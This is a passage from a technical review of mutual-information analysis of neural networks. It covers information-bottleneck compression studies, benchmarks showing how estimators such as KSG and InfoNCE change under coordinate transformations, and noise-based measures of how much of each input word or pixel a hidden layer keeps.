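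Saxe and colleagues found support for one part of the original intuition in a linear network with 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that didn't. The layer's total information about the input kept rising, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose briefly and then fell. The fall happened while the network was learning the task, not in a later phase. They assumed noise of a fixed size in the hidden layer to make these quantities finite, so their values depend on the size chosen.

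### Noise inside the network

Goldfeld and colleagues made the mutual information finite by adding independent Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden neuron, during both training and use. Different inputs then produce overlapping distributions of activations, so a hidden state no longer identifies its input with certainty. Moderate noise did little harm to accuracy on MNIST. A network without noise made about 50 errors on the validation images, compared with 51 for noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 86 for 0.2 and about 2,200 for 0.5.

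This removes the scaling problem described above because, as with continuous dropout, the noise is part of the network. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones now halves the noise that reaches the next layer. The rescaled network therefore behaves differently, so its mutual information should differ too.

Goldfeld and colleagues estimated the mutual information as h(Z) − h(Z|X), the difference between two differential entropies in the same coordinates. They estimated h(Z) by running the whole dataset through the network and centering a Gaussian on each resulting point, and h(Z|X) by running each input through many times with fresh noise. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of neurons. According to their theory, they needed 4 billion samples for one layer of the small network to guarantee an error within about 10% of the plotted range.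 They used 4 million after checking that more samples did not change the result.

An example with a single tanh neuron shows what the estimates track. The neuron receives four equally likely inputs, with −3, −1 and 1 in one class and 3 in the other. Initially the weight is zero, so all four clouds coincide and the output carries no information about the input. If training separates the clouds completely, the information is 2 bits. As the weight grows further, the outputs for the three inputs in the same class move towards −1 and their clouds merge. Merging two of them leaves 1.5 bits, and merging all three leaves 0.81 bits, which is still enough to identify the class.

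Goldfeld and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a noisy version of the 2017 tanh network. The information in its fifth layer rose until epoch 28 as the clouds spread apart, then began to fall around epoch 80, when clouds from the same class started to cluster. The binned entropy followed a similar path, though with different values. They concluded that the earlier experiments had been tracking this clustering.

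Clustering was not necessary for good performance. Constraining the weights so that neurons rarely reached the flat ends of tanh eliminated the compression, and accuracy on new data was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint. In the unconstrained network, the error on new data began to rise at around epoch 3,200 while two of the layers were still compressing.

The amount of noise still affects the conclusion. If the noise in the one-neuron example is large, the three clouds from the same class overlap from the beginning, so merging them loses no information. The information then only rises as the two classes separate. Both results are correct for their own networks, but neither measures how much information a noiseless network loses. Conserved differential information, also called renormalized mutual information, needs no added noise but depends on the coordinates of the input.

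### Invariance as a drawback in training

Some researchers also used the information bottleneck as a training objective, adjusting the weights to minimize I(X;Z) − β·I(Z;Y). Amjad and Geiger showed that this cannot work directly in a deterministic network. With continuous inputs, I(X;Z) is infinite for almost all weights. With a finite dataset, the objective changes only when two inputs with different hidden states come to share one, or the reverse. Its gradient is therefore zero for almost all weights, so gradient descent cannot minimize it.

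Even perfect optimization would not remove the problem that mutual information is invariant under invertible transformations. Amjad and Geiger argue that a good hidden state should be informative about the class, contain no unnecessary detail, allow a simple decision rule, and tolerate small disturbances of the input. The objective covers only the first two requirements. The earlier example of outputs that alternate between classes showed that it ignores the simplicity of the decision rule.

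To examine robustness, they compared two neurons on a problem with two input features. One neuron adds the features, which leaves almost no gap between its outputs for the two classes. The other uses only the second feature, which leaves a wide gap. Both score the same on the objective, but the first can misclassify a slightly distorted input that the second classifies correctly.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had recognized the problem in their own paper, writing that invariance "comes with a high cost". Without noise, mutual information can't distinguish a simple rule from one that assigns labels almost at random. They therefore added noise to the rule, so that patterns near the boundary between the classes have uncertain labels. Adding noise to the hidden state has a similar effect. In Amjad and Geiger's example of alternating outputs, a little noise makes neighbouring classes overlap and lowers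 I(Z;Y), so the network with the simple threshold then scores better on the objective.

*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* describes the variational information bottleneck, which maps each input to a Gaussian distribution instead of a single point and penalizes distributions that differ from a fixed reference. Networks trained this way performed better on new data and were harder to fool with deliberately altered images. Amjad and Geiger credit such successes to the noise and the modified objective rather than to the information bottleneck itself. If they are right, the method became useful when it gave up some of the invariance that had made mutual information appealing.

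### Bins that adapt to the activations

In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) kept the binning but questioned how Saxe and colleagues had applied it to ReLU networks. The largest activations in a ReLU network can differ by a factor of 100 between layers and between stages of training. If the bins extend to the largest value ever reached, the activations in a layer where they are small may all fall into the lowest bin.

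Chelombiev and colleagues instead chose new bins for each layer at each epoch, so that every bin contained the same number of distinct activation values. The result therefore depends less on coordinates. Doubling or cubing every activation in a layer preserves the order of the activations, so each stays in the same bin and the entropy does not change. Rescaling neurons by different factors, rotating the activation space, or changing the number of bins can still change the entropy.

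They also tried noise whose variance grew in proportion to a layer's largest activation. This compensates only partly for scale, because doubling the activations quadruples the variance of the signal but only doubles that of the noise. The measured information therefore still increases.

With adaptive bins, the behavior of ReLU networks depended on their random starting weights. Some compressed first and fitted later, some only fitted, and some did neither. The average over 50 networks was almost flat. Several other activation functions that do not level off at both ends showed compression on average, which contradicts the view that compression requires a function like tanh. A penalty on large weights increased compression in ReLU networks. Only compression in the output layer correlated with better accuracy on new data.

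Other studies reported compression in ReLU networks too, including the studies of convolutional image networks listed in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. These results do not directly contradict those of Saxe and colleagues, because the studies used different bins and noise levels and so largely measured different aspects of how activations spread out.

### Networks with a limited set of activations

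Measuring mutual information requires no artificial bins when a network can store only a limited set of activation values. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) trained networks with low-precision activations and computed the mutual information exactly. Information about the input rose early in training in both tanh and ReLU layers, but the hidden ReLU layers did not compress afterwards. In larger networks, even low precision left enough distinct hidden states to identify every input, so the layers lost no input information.

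In the most thorough recent study, *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained 375 networks whose measured neurons output 1 for a positive sum and 0 otherwise. The mutual information between the input and a layer is then the entropy of the layer's pattern of zeros and ones. This entropy is finite and describes the network as it actually runs. It stays the same if the two values are relabelled, or if the weights and biases that feed a neuron are doubled, because doubling them does not change the sign of the sum.

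The entropy must still be estimated from a limited number of examples. A layer of 20 binary neurons has about a million possible patterns. If almost every example produces its own pattern, the estimate stays close to the logarithm of the number of examples, whatever the true entropy is. Nothnagel and Geiger estimate that 10,000 examples suffice for about ten binary neurons, and 800 for about seven. A layer of eight neurons with 8-bit activations could require around 10³⁵ examples. They therefore consider many earlier estimates unreliable, including some for networks in which the true mutual information is finite.

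Within the reliable range, compression was common. In most experiments, the information at the end of training was at least 25% below its maximum. In one network trained on MNIST, it fell to just above log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, which suggests that the layer ended up using about one pattern for each digit. This is a real loss of information about the input, because different images produce identical hidden states, so no later layer can distinguish them.

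In the examples that Nothnagel and Geiger plotted, however, the information was highest at the first epoch, without the early rise seen in the 2017 experiment. They suggest that the rise came from binning the activations. A network with small random weights produces tanh activations close to zero, which fall into only a few bins. A binary network with the same weights produces varied patterns of zeros and ones from the start.

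More compressed networks were not reliably more accurate. Nothnagel and Geiger ranked networks by information about the input and by accuracy on validation data, then computed the correlation between the rankings for each type of network and dataset. It ranged from −0.76, where more compressed networks tended to be more accurate, to 0.86, where they tended to be less accurate. A layer can lose information about the input by dropping irrelevant detail or by failing to learn the task, and the amount of information does not distinguish these cases. The study covers only small layers, so it does not show whether large networks behave the same way.

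### Is the geometric squeezing real?

The clustering that the binned curves tracked is a real change in the network. Goldfeld and colleagues checked this without estimating entropy, by measuring distances between hidden states in a noiseless image classifier. In the raw images, the distances between pictures of the same digit overlapped substantially with those between pictures of different digits. After one epoch of training, the two sets of distances were separate in the last two layers. Binned entropy did not reflect this change in this network. Even with only two bins per neuron, it stayed near 13.3 bits, the maximum for 10,000 images, in every layer throughout training.

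Whether clustering counts as a loss of information depends on how precisely later stages can read the activations. Suppose training reduces the distance between two hidden states from 1 to 0.001. A later layer with a weight of 1,000 can restore the original distance, so in exact arithmetic nothing is lost. But if the next stage adds noise of size 0.1 or stores only one decimal place, it can no longer tell the two states apart. A measure that ignores clustering would miss this practical loss.

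Binned entropy can therefore be a reasonable measure of how finely a layer separates its inputs at a stated resolution. The resolution needs a justification, such as the noise in a device or the precision of stored values. The 2017 network used neither bins nor noise, so measuring it with thirty equal bins on the tanh scale had no such justification. Its activations do cluster, but the claim that its layers steadily lose mutual information with the input does not hold.

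Researchers still use the information plane. *Understanding the role of autoencoders for stiff dynamical systems using information theory* (2025) reports a short fitting phase and a longer compression phase, which it says fine-tunes the network's predictions. *ConceptM³oE* (2026), a study of interpretable models for analysing tissue images, treats lower mutual information with the input as a sign of a good intermediate layer, provided the layer keeps its information about the label. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* states that compression depends strongly on the activation function and the estimator. A falling curve in an information plane plot can come from discarded detail, tighter clusters or a change of scale, and the plot alone is not enough to tell which.

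## Tests of mutual-information estimators on transformed data

The proof that mutual information is invariant under invertible maps uses the true probability densities. Someone studying a network has only a finite sample of inputs and activations, and must estimate the mutual information from it. Estimators use distances, bins or small neural networks, all of which are sensitive to coordinates. An invertible map can therefore change the estimate without changing the mutual information.

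### Forty tasks with known answers

Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023) measured the size of this effect in *Beyond Normal*. They started from distributions whose mutual information can be calculated from a formula, mainly normal distributions, and applied continuous one-to-one maps to them. These maps don't change the true mutual information, so any systematic change in an estimate is due to estimator error.

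Czyż and colleagues built 40 tasks in this way, most with 1 to 25 dimensions per variable. The true mutual information goes up to about 2 nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). For each task, they ran nine estimators on ten samples of 10,000 points. Four of the estimators, including MINE and InfoNCE, train a neural network. Others use bins or, like the KSG estimator, nearest neighbours. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) assumes normal distributions and computes mutual information from correlations. Before estimating, they standardized every coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which removes the effect of simple changes of units.

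In one group of tasks, each variable has three coordinates, and the true mutual information is 1.0 nat. The table gives the average estimates in nats.

| Estimator | Original normal data | Each coordinate made uniform | Tails stretched | Spiral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| KSG | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| InfoNCE | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| MINE | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

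Maps that act on each coordinate separately did little harm here, although stronger stretching of the tails did more harm in other tests. The spiral map was the hardest. It rotates each point around the origin by an angle that grows with the squared distance from the origin.

A simpler version of the test shows why the spiral makes mutual information hard to estimate. X has two independent standard normal coordinates, and Z has a correlation of 0.8 with the first, which gives 0.51 nats of mutual information. The spiral moves points only along circles, so X remains standard normal and its differential entropy stays the same. But the map bends the straight-line relationship between X and Z. If it rotates each point by v times its squared distance from the origin, the strongest correlation between Z and any direction in X falls from 0.8 to 0.8/(1 + 4v²). At v = 1/2 this correlation is 0.4, and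 CCA would compute 0.09 nats from it. The other estimators also got worse as v increased.

A network's layers rearrange activations too. If an estimate falls from one layer to the next, the later layer may have lost information, or it may hold the same information in a form the estimator handles badly.

Errors also grow with the true mutual information and with the number of dimensions. On normal data with three coordinates per variable, the neural estimators were accurate up to about 5 nats, but only up to about 2 nats after the spiral transformation. When only two pairs of coordinates carried the information, KSG recovered about 70% of it in five dimensions per variable and 10% in 25. In the 25-dimensional task, the histogram estimator gave 9.2 nats when the true value was 1.0. Its estimate is the natural logarithm of 10,000, which is the result when each of 10,000 points falls into its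 own bin.

### Counting nearest neighbours

KSG, which *Estimating Mutual Information* introduced, takes its name from the initials of Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. Given N pairs of an input and its activation, it goes through the following steps for each pair:

1. Measure the distance to every other pair, defined as the distance between the inputs or the distance between the activations, whichever is larger.
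2. Find the k-th nearest pair and call its distance r.
3. Count the inputs that lie closer than r to this input, whatever their activations. Call this number n_x.
4. Count the activations that lie closer than r to this activation, whatever their inputs. Call this number n_z.

The estimate in nats is

ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_z + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The estimate is therefore roughly the average of ln[kN/(n_x·n_z)].

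For example, take N = 10,000 and k = 10, and suppose that 200 inputs and 200 activations lie within r of a given pair. If inputs and activations were unrelated, about 2% of 2% of the pairs, or 4, would have both within r. The actual number is 10, or 2.5 times as many, so this pair contributes ln 2.5, or about 0.9 nats.

Step 1 depends on scale because it compares a distance between inputs with a distance between activations. Multiplying both variables by the same factor does not change the estimate. But if only the activations are multiplied by a huge factor, distances between activations alone determine which pairs are nearest. Then n_z is k − 1, and all N − 1 other inputs lie within distance r. The formula becomes ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ψ(N) − ψ(k), which is zero however much information the activation carries.

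*Estimating Mutual Information* recommends first rescaling both variables to unit variance, which does not change the true mutual information. For one very skewed distribution, KSG failed on the raw values but gave excellent results on their logarithms. Another common step is to replace each value by its rank. This removes the effect of any increasing transformation of a single coordinate, but it cannot undo a spiral, which mixes coordinates. When Czyż and colleagues tried a similar step in their benchmark, it made little difference on most tasks and sometimes made the estimates worse.

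### InfoNCE and the size of the batch

InfoNCE, which Aaron van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how well a neural network can match inputs to their activations. It takes a batch of K pairs and trains a network, the critic, to give each combination of an input x and an activation z a score T(x,z). For each input, the scores of all K activations become probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of the correct match is

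q_i = exp T(x_i,z_i) / Σ_j exp T(x_i,z_j).

Training adjusts the critic to raise these probabilities, and the estimate is

ln K + average of ln q_i.

A critic that guesses at random gives each activation a probability of 1/K, and the estimate is zero. A perfect critic gives the correct activation a probability of 1, and the estimate is ln K, the highest possible estimate whatever the true mutual information is. On new data, the estimate is on average no higher than the true value, and a poor critic can make it much lower.

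With a batch of 256 pairs, the size that Czyż and colleagues used in training, InfoNCE's estimate cannot exceed 5.5 nats, or 8 bits. Each layer of the small tanh network from 2017 holds 12 bits about the input, so InfoNCE with this batch size would underestimate the information by at least 4 bits. Doubling the batch raises the limit by only one bit but quadruples the number of combinations to score.

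Unlike KSG, InfoNCE does not use distances. If an invertible map replaces z by g(z), a critic that first undoes the map can give every combination the same score as before. The best possible estimate is therefore invariant, but a real critic has limited size, data and training time. Czyż and colleagues used critics with two hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons and trained them on half of each sample. Rescaling the data affects such a network's initial scores and its training, and after a spiral transformation the network must also learn to unwind the data.

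### How much information can a sample guarantee?

Lower bounds on mutual information have a more general limit that larger batches and better critics do not remove. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) considered any method that computes a lower bound from N samples and is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. They proved that, when N is at least 50, the bound from any such method is no higher than 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time, even if the true mutual information is far higher.

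To see why, suppose that a researcher records 10,000 hidden states and finds no repeats. The distribution may have infinitely many possible values, but 10,000 samples from a distribution over 10 billion equally likely hidden states would almost always be different too. The entropy of that second distribution is only 23 nats, or 33 bits, and mutual information cannot exceed it. A method that has to be right for every distribution therefore cannot guarantee much more than 33 bits from these samples. By the formula, guaranteeing 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples.

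The theorem limits what can be guaranteed about mutual information, but it still allows large estimates. A researcher who assumes that the data are normally distributed can estimate a large value from correlations, and the result is as reliable as that assumption. McAllester and Stratos proposed an estimator that models two entropies separately and subtracts one from the other. It can also return large values, but nobody can be sure whether they are above or below the true mutual information.

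### Does scale dependence extend to mutual information?

Mutual information does not depend on scale, as the noisy-neuron example showed, but some estimators of it do. Truong and Giuliani (2026) write in *An Invariant Measure for Differential Entropy* that the scale dependence of differential entropy "extends to mutual information", which is true only of those estimators.

The evidence comes from a test on three independent normal variables with standard deviations of 0.1, 1 and 10. The true mutual information between any two is zero, whatever units are used. A standard nearest-neighbour estimate was close to zero for two of the pairs, but it became increasingly negative for the pair with standard deviations of 0.1 and 10, although mutual information cannot be negative.

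For two variables X and Z, the estimator computed mutual information as h(X) + h(Z) − h(X,Z), where h(X,Z) is the joint entropy. It estimated the joint entropy from straight-line distances, treating the density as constant within a circle around each point that reached its nearest neighbours. When X and Z have very different scales, this circle can be wider than the whole range of the narrower variable. The circle then includes empty space, so the estimator overestimates the joint entropy and underestimates the mutual information.

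Truong and Giuliani correct this by dividing each variable by the median distance between its neighbouring values before estimating, so the estimate no longer depends on either variable's units. They call the result invariant mutual information, but the logarithms of the two divisors cancel in the formula, so it is ordinary mutual information with a better estimator. They acknowledge that their method handles only rescaling and shifts, not general changes of coordinates.

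### High dimensions and network representations

Newer estimators still have this problem. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) trained invertible neural networks to bend normally distributed data into shapes such as circles and crescents. All the estimators they tested did much worse on the bent data, and no type of estimator was best across the benchmark.

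The effect was also large in high dimensions. One of the estimators, MINDE-C, which trains a diffusion model, was tested with 64 dimensions per variable, 100,000 training samples and a true value of 128 nats. Its estimate was about 100 nats for normally distributed data, but only about 50 after an invertible map made each coordinate uniform, which left the true value unchanged. A researcher who didn't know the true value would have concluded that the second dataset held half as much information.

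Results on network representations were better when the variables shared little information. Foresti and colleagues took embeddings (the vectors a network computes to represent its inputs) from an image classifier and paired images of the same class. *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (Lee and Rhee, 2024) also used same-class pairs to control the true mutual information on real data. If the two images share only their class, the mutual information equals the entropy of the class label, which is at most 2.3 nats for ten classes.

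With 512-dimensional embeddings, InfoNCE and two versions of MINE were within 0.05 nats of the true value. KSG did not finish in the available time, and MINDE-C was numerically unstable. On raw images of handwritten digits, the two MINE versions had errors of up to 0.40 and 1.36 nats. The classifier had evidently made the class easy to read from its embeddings.

*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) similarly reports that neural estimators can be reliable in high dimensions if a small number of underlying variables accounts for the dependence. A class label satisfies this condition, but the information that a hidden state holds about a whole image or text may not, so success with labels does not show that these estimators can measure that information.

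Some researchers compress the data before estimating mutual information. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* uses an autoencoder, a network that reduces its input to a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. Compression leaves the mutual information unchanged if the reconstruction is perfect, but can otherwise remove all of it. The paper proves that this total loss occurs for some distributions under the linear compression with the smallest reconstruction error, because the directions in which the data vary most may be unrelated to the other variable.

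In *Mutual Information Estimation via Normalizing Flows*, Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues avoid this loss by training an invertible network to move the data into coordinates where mutual information is easier to estimate. The invariance of mutual information lets a researcher choose the coordinates that suit the estimator.

### Re-estimating after a change of coordinates

Researchers can test their own estimates in the same way, even when they don't know the true value:

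1. Estimate the mutual information several times with different random seeds, to find out how much the estimate varies by itself.
2. Apply an invertible map to the recorded activations. Useful choices are a separate scale factor for each neuron, a random rotation, the inverse hyperbolic sine of each activation (which compresses large values), and a spiral.
3. Repeat the estimate with the same inputs, sample size and settings.
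4. Report the original estimate, the new estimate for each map, and the variation between seeds.

If the method adds noise to the activations, the noise must come before the map, since invariance holds only in that order. The map must also be mild enough that rounding does not merge different activations. At least one map should be one that the estimator's preprocessing does not cancel. For example, an estimator that standardizes its data passes a rescaling test automatically.

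A stable estimate can still be wrong. InfoNCE may stay at its ceiling under every map, and a histogram with one point per bin always gives ln N. Shuffling the activations among the inputs helps detect the histogram error, because it makes the true value zero while the estimate stays at ln N.

Unstable estimates limit the comparisons a study can support. Suppose the MINE estimates for two layers differ by 0.3 nats, and a spiral transformation lowers the estimate for one of them by 0.5 nats, as it did in the three-dimensional task. The difference between the layers could then come entirely from how they arrange their activations, so the study should not present it as a difference in information.

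## How much of an input word a hidden state keeps

The mutual information between inputs and a layer is one number for a whole dataset. Someone who wants to know why a model misread a particular sentence needs a finer measure, such as how much of each word remains in a given hidden state. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019) proposed one for language models in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*. Gradient-based explanations do not allow fair comparisons between layers or between models, because they can highlight a layer merely for having large weights. Guan, Wang and colleagues chose mutual information to make such comparisons possible, but they computed a differential entropy that depends on the coordinates of the input.

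### Finding the largest harmless noise

Guan and colleagues start from

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z),

where X is the input sentence and Z the hidden state. They treat H(X) as a constant and set it aside. The other term, H(X|Z), is the uncertainty about the sentence that remains once the hidden state is known, so they take it as the information that the layer has discarded. They assume that the words are independent, which lets them write this uncertainty as a sum over words.

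A language model represents each input word by its embedding, a vector of K numbers. For a sentence with hidden state z, the method estimates how far each embedding could vary without changing z much:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise to the embeddings, with standard deviation σᵢ in all K coordinates of word i.
2. Run the noisy sentence through the network and measure the squared distance between the new hidden state and z.
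3. Adjust the σᵢ to make the noise as large as possible while moving the hidden state as little as possible.
4. Convert each σᵢ into the entropy of the noise, (K/2) log₂(2πe) + K log₂ σᵢ.

Step 3 minimizes the loss

L = −Σ log σᵢ + (1/Kλ) · E‖z̃ − z‖² / σ_Z²,

where z̃ is the hidden state of the noisy sentence, σ_Z² is the variance of the hidden states, and λ sets how much movement is acceptable. If a word can absorb a lot of noise, its σᵢ is large, and the method concludes that the hidden state has discarded most of it.

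*merge two notebooks* (Frozenmad, 2019), an update to Microsoft's tutorial on the method, illustrates this with a hidden state that is a weighted sum of five 256-dimensional word vectors, with weights 10, 20, 5, −20 and −10. For a weighted sum, we can solve the minimization by hand, and σᵢ is proportional to √λ divided by the absolute value of the word's weight. The third word therefore gets four times as much noise as the second, and its entropy is 2 × 256 = 512 bits higher. Doubling λ raises every word's entropy by 128 bits, so the absolute values depend on the researcher's choice of λ.

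### More bits than a word can hold

The tutorial also applies the method to the third layer of the language model BERT (K = 768) for the sentence "rare bird has more than enough charm to make it memorable." The fitted σ is 0.136 for "charm" and 0.263 for "to". Step 4 converts these values to −641 and 93 bits, respectively.

Neither number can be an amount of information about which word was in the sentence. A word from a vocabulary of 30,000 has an entropy of at most 14.9 bits, so a hidden state can lose only between 0 and 14.9 bits. The formula gives values outside this range because Gaussian noise fills the space between embeddings, where there are no words. If no other word's embedding lies within the noise around "to", the word may still be identifiable with certainty from the hidden state, in which case the true loss is zero. The fitted σ measures how sensitive the hidden state is to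 small changes in an embedding, which can be useful but is not mutual information. Microsoft's *Model Explainability* page nevertheless lists the tutorial under "Interpreting DNN Layers using Mutual Information".

Suppose that someone doubles all of BERT's embeddings and adjusts the later weights so that every hidden state stays the same. The largest harmless noise doubles too. By the change-of-coordinates formula, each word's entropy rises by one bit per dimension:

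| Embeddings | "charm" | "to" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −641 | 93 | 734 |
| Doubled | 127 | 861 | 734 |

Both entropies use the same coordinates, so a change of units adds the same amount to each and the difference stays at 734 bits. The conclusion that this layer is more sensitive to "charm" than to "to" therefore doesn't depend on the units, although the value of each entropy does.

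This cancellation happens only if the change stretches the space around both words by the same factor. The method also uses the same σ in every direction, so it is sensitive to changes that stretch some coordinates more than others. For example, a hidden state might respond to the two coordinates of one word's embedding with strengths 3 and 1, and to those of a second word's embedding with strengths 2 and 2. The allowed noise depends on the sum of the squared strengths, which is 10 for the first word and 8 for the second, so the first word seems better preserved. Doubling the first coordinate of every embedding halves the corresponding strengths. The sums become 3.25 and 5, and the order reverses. With a separate noise level for each coordinate, both entropies would have risen by one bit and kept their order.

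### A network that reverses sequences

Guan and colleagues tested the method on a task with a known solution. They trained a two-layer LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, to reverse sequences of the words a, b, c and d. It reached 81% accuracy on new data. They then plotted σ for every word at each step.

To produce the next output word, the network has to match the words it has just produced to their place in the input. The plots showed this pattern. For example, when the decoder (the part that produces the output) had just received c and b, the last hidden layer was sensitive mainly to those two words and to a, b and c in the input, and the next output was a. Two older methods, one based on gradients and one on perturbing the input, showed the same pattern less clearly, and a third didn't show it clearly at all.

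All the words in this comparison share one embedding space, so a change of units multiplies every σ by the same factor and doesn't change the pattern. The result supports using the method to find which words affect a hidden state. However, Guan and colleagues compared the methods by how their heat maps looked and did not score them against the correct pattern.

### Comparing the layers of one model

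They next trained a four-layer LSTM to classify the sentiment of sentences from SST-2, a standard benchmark. The allowed noise grew from layer to layer, which they interpreted as the model gradually focusing on the most important parts of the sentence.

The units of the embeddings can't explain this trend, since the embeddings are the same for all four layers. H(X) is also the same for every layer, so leaving it out shifts all the results equally. The scale of the hidden states doesn't matter either, because the loss divides by their variance. Doubling the hidden states quadruples both the squared distance and the variance, so their ratio stays the same.

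Dividing by one variance doesn't correct for neurons with different scales. In a ReLU layer, multiplying one neuron's activations by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's output unchanged, as shown earlier. But that neuron would then account for most of the squared distance, and the method would mainly show which words affect it. The comparison between layers therefore doesn't depend on the units of the input, but it can still depend on the coordinates chosen for the hidden state.

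### Does the comparison between models correct for embedding size?

Guan and colleagues also compared models with different embeddings, so H(X) is not constant across them. Doubling the embedding values of a model with K = 768 raises H(X|Z) by 768 bits per word. It raises H(X), the differential entropy of the embeddings, by the same amount, so the mutual information doesn't change, but H(X|Z) alone makes the model appear to have discarded 768 more bits of each word. The method doesn't correct for this, because its loss contains the variance of the hidden states but not that of the embeddings. It also doesn't adjust for K, although the same σ gives three times as large an entropy at K = 768 as at K = 256. The heat maps show σ directly, which avoids the problem with K but not the one with embedding scale. Frozenmad's tutorial recommends setting a parameter named "scale" to ten times the standard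 deviation of the embedding weights, but its BERT example doesn't set it.

One possible correction is to compare each σᵢ with the standard deviation τ of the model's own embeddings. The quantity K log₂(τ/σᵢ) is the difference between two Gaussian entropies in the same coordinates, so it doesn't change when the embeddings are all scaled by two. Dividing it by K gives an average per dimension, which makes models with different K easier to compare.

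The lack of a correction affects the published comparisons differently. In one experiment, Guan and colleagues varied the strength of a penalty on large weights in a small transformer with 256-dimensional embeddings. With the strongest penalty, the last hidden layer was sensitive only to "rare" in the sentence about the bird. With half that penalty, it was also sensitive to "charm". They concluded that a strong penalty leaves the model with too little information. If the penalty also shrank the embeddings, it would have reduced σ and made the heavily penalized models seem to keep more information, so a correction would strengthen the conclusion.

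They also compared BERT with a transformer, an LSTM and a convolutional network, all trained from scratch. On SST-2, BERT was 93% accurate and the others 82 to 85%. BERT's final hidden state was most sensitive to words such as "film" and "comedy", while the other models often relied on words such as "and" and "the". Changing any model's units would not affect this finding, because it compares words within each model before comparing the resulting patterns across models. It would affect a claim that one model keeps more of a given word than another.

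The comparison across training is the weakest. Guan and colleagues reported that the LSTM's layers first gained information about the input and then compressed it, while BERT's layers changed little. But if training also changes the embeddings, H(X) changes between epochs. With 768 dimensions, the apparent loss rises by 106 bits per word when the embeddings grow by 10%, even if the hidden states stay the same. Growing embeddings could therefore explain part of the reported compression.

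### Concepts that seem to emerge in later layers

Guan and colleagues also used the fitted noise to study attributes of words. For "unhappiness", they measured how much more probable the word was, given the hidden state, than other words from a category such as nouns or negative emotions. The gap shrank in later layers of all four models. They concluded that later layers rely more on the categories and less on the specific word.

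If the probabilities come from the method's fitted Gaussian, the gap equals the average squared distance between the embedding of "unhappiness" and those of the category's words, divided by 2σ². These distances are the same at every layer, so the gap shrinks whenever σ grows, and the categories stay in the same order. The trend would then add nothing to the earlier finding that σ increases, and the differences between categories would describe the embeddings rather than the layers.

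### From words to pixels

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantification and Analysis of Layer-wise and Pixel-wise Information Discarding*, applied the method to image networks, with a separate σᵢ for each pixel. Pixel values come from the dataset and not from the network, which removes one problem with comparing models. They compare total entropy only between networks that share a dataset and an input size.

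They also changed the normalization. For each layer, they measure how far a small, equal amount of noise in every pixel moves the hidden state, and allow the fitted noise to move it by a fixed multiple of that distance. In an early version of the paper, *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks* (2019), Ma, Zhang and colleagues divided one layer's weights and biases by 4 and multiplied the next layer's weights by 4 to compensate. Their measure stayed the same, while the results of gradient-based methods changed.

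The early version covers nine networks. Deeper networks usually discarded more information than shallow ones, as did networks deliberately damaged by inserting a narrow block of layers. Small networks trained to imitate a larger one discarded less than ones trained in the ordinary way.

These results may not show how much of the image a layer keeps. Suppose one layer passes on an image unchanged and another passes on only the sum of its pixels. Independent noise in the pixels moves both hidden states by the same average squared distance, Σσᵢ². Equal noise in every pixel also moves both by the same distance, so the normalization is identical. The measure therefore gives both layers the same score, although only the first keeps the whole image. For layers that compute weighted sums, the score reflects how unevenly the layer responds to different pixels.

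The reason is the assumption of independent noise. Raising one pixel and lowering another by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged, so the pixels could vary enormously if their noise were coordinated, but independent changes don't reliably cancel. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that pixels are not independent and say they assume Gaussian noise for simplicity. The same problem arises for words if a hidden state contains only the average of their embeddings.

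The Gaussian shape also limits the noise by forcing it to be symmetric. If a ReLU neuron's weighted sum is just below zero, lowering it has no effect, but raising it slightly can activate the neuron. Symmetric noise must therefore be small in both directions to limit the effect of increases. Both assumptions restrict the search for the largest entropy, so for a given tolerance the method can only underestimate how much the input could vary.

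Ma and colleagues themselves discuss the summing layer, where every pixel is used but none can be recovered. They introduced a second measure for the reverse case, in which a layer ignores some pixels but a decoder can still infer them from others. They train the decoder to reconstruct the image from the hidden state and calculate an entropy from its errors. This measure is closer to probing, which trains a small model to read a property from the hidden state.

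### Subtracting the background

Ma and colleagues also measure concentration, the average entropy of the background pixels minus that of the pixels showing the object. If σ is 0.4 in the background and 0.1 on the object, the concentration is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Rescaling the pixel values from 0–1 to 0–255 doesn't change it. More accurate networks usually had higher concentration.

*Explaining Knowledge Distillation by Quantifying the Knowledge* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the same subtraction to study distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. It divides each image into a 16 by 16 grid and counts the cells whose entropy is more than a threshold b, usually 0.2, below the background average. With natural logarithms and b = 0.2, a cell is counted if its σ is at least 18% below the geometric mean of the background values. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022)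 call these cells knowledge points in a follow-up, *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification*.

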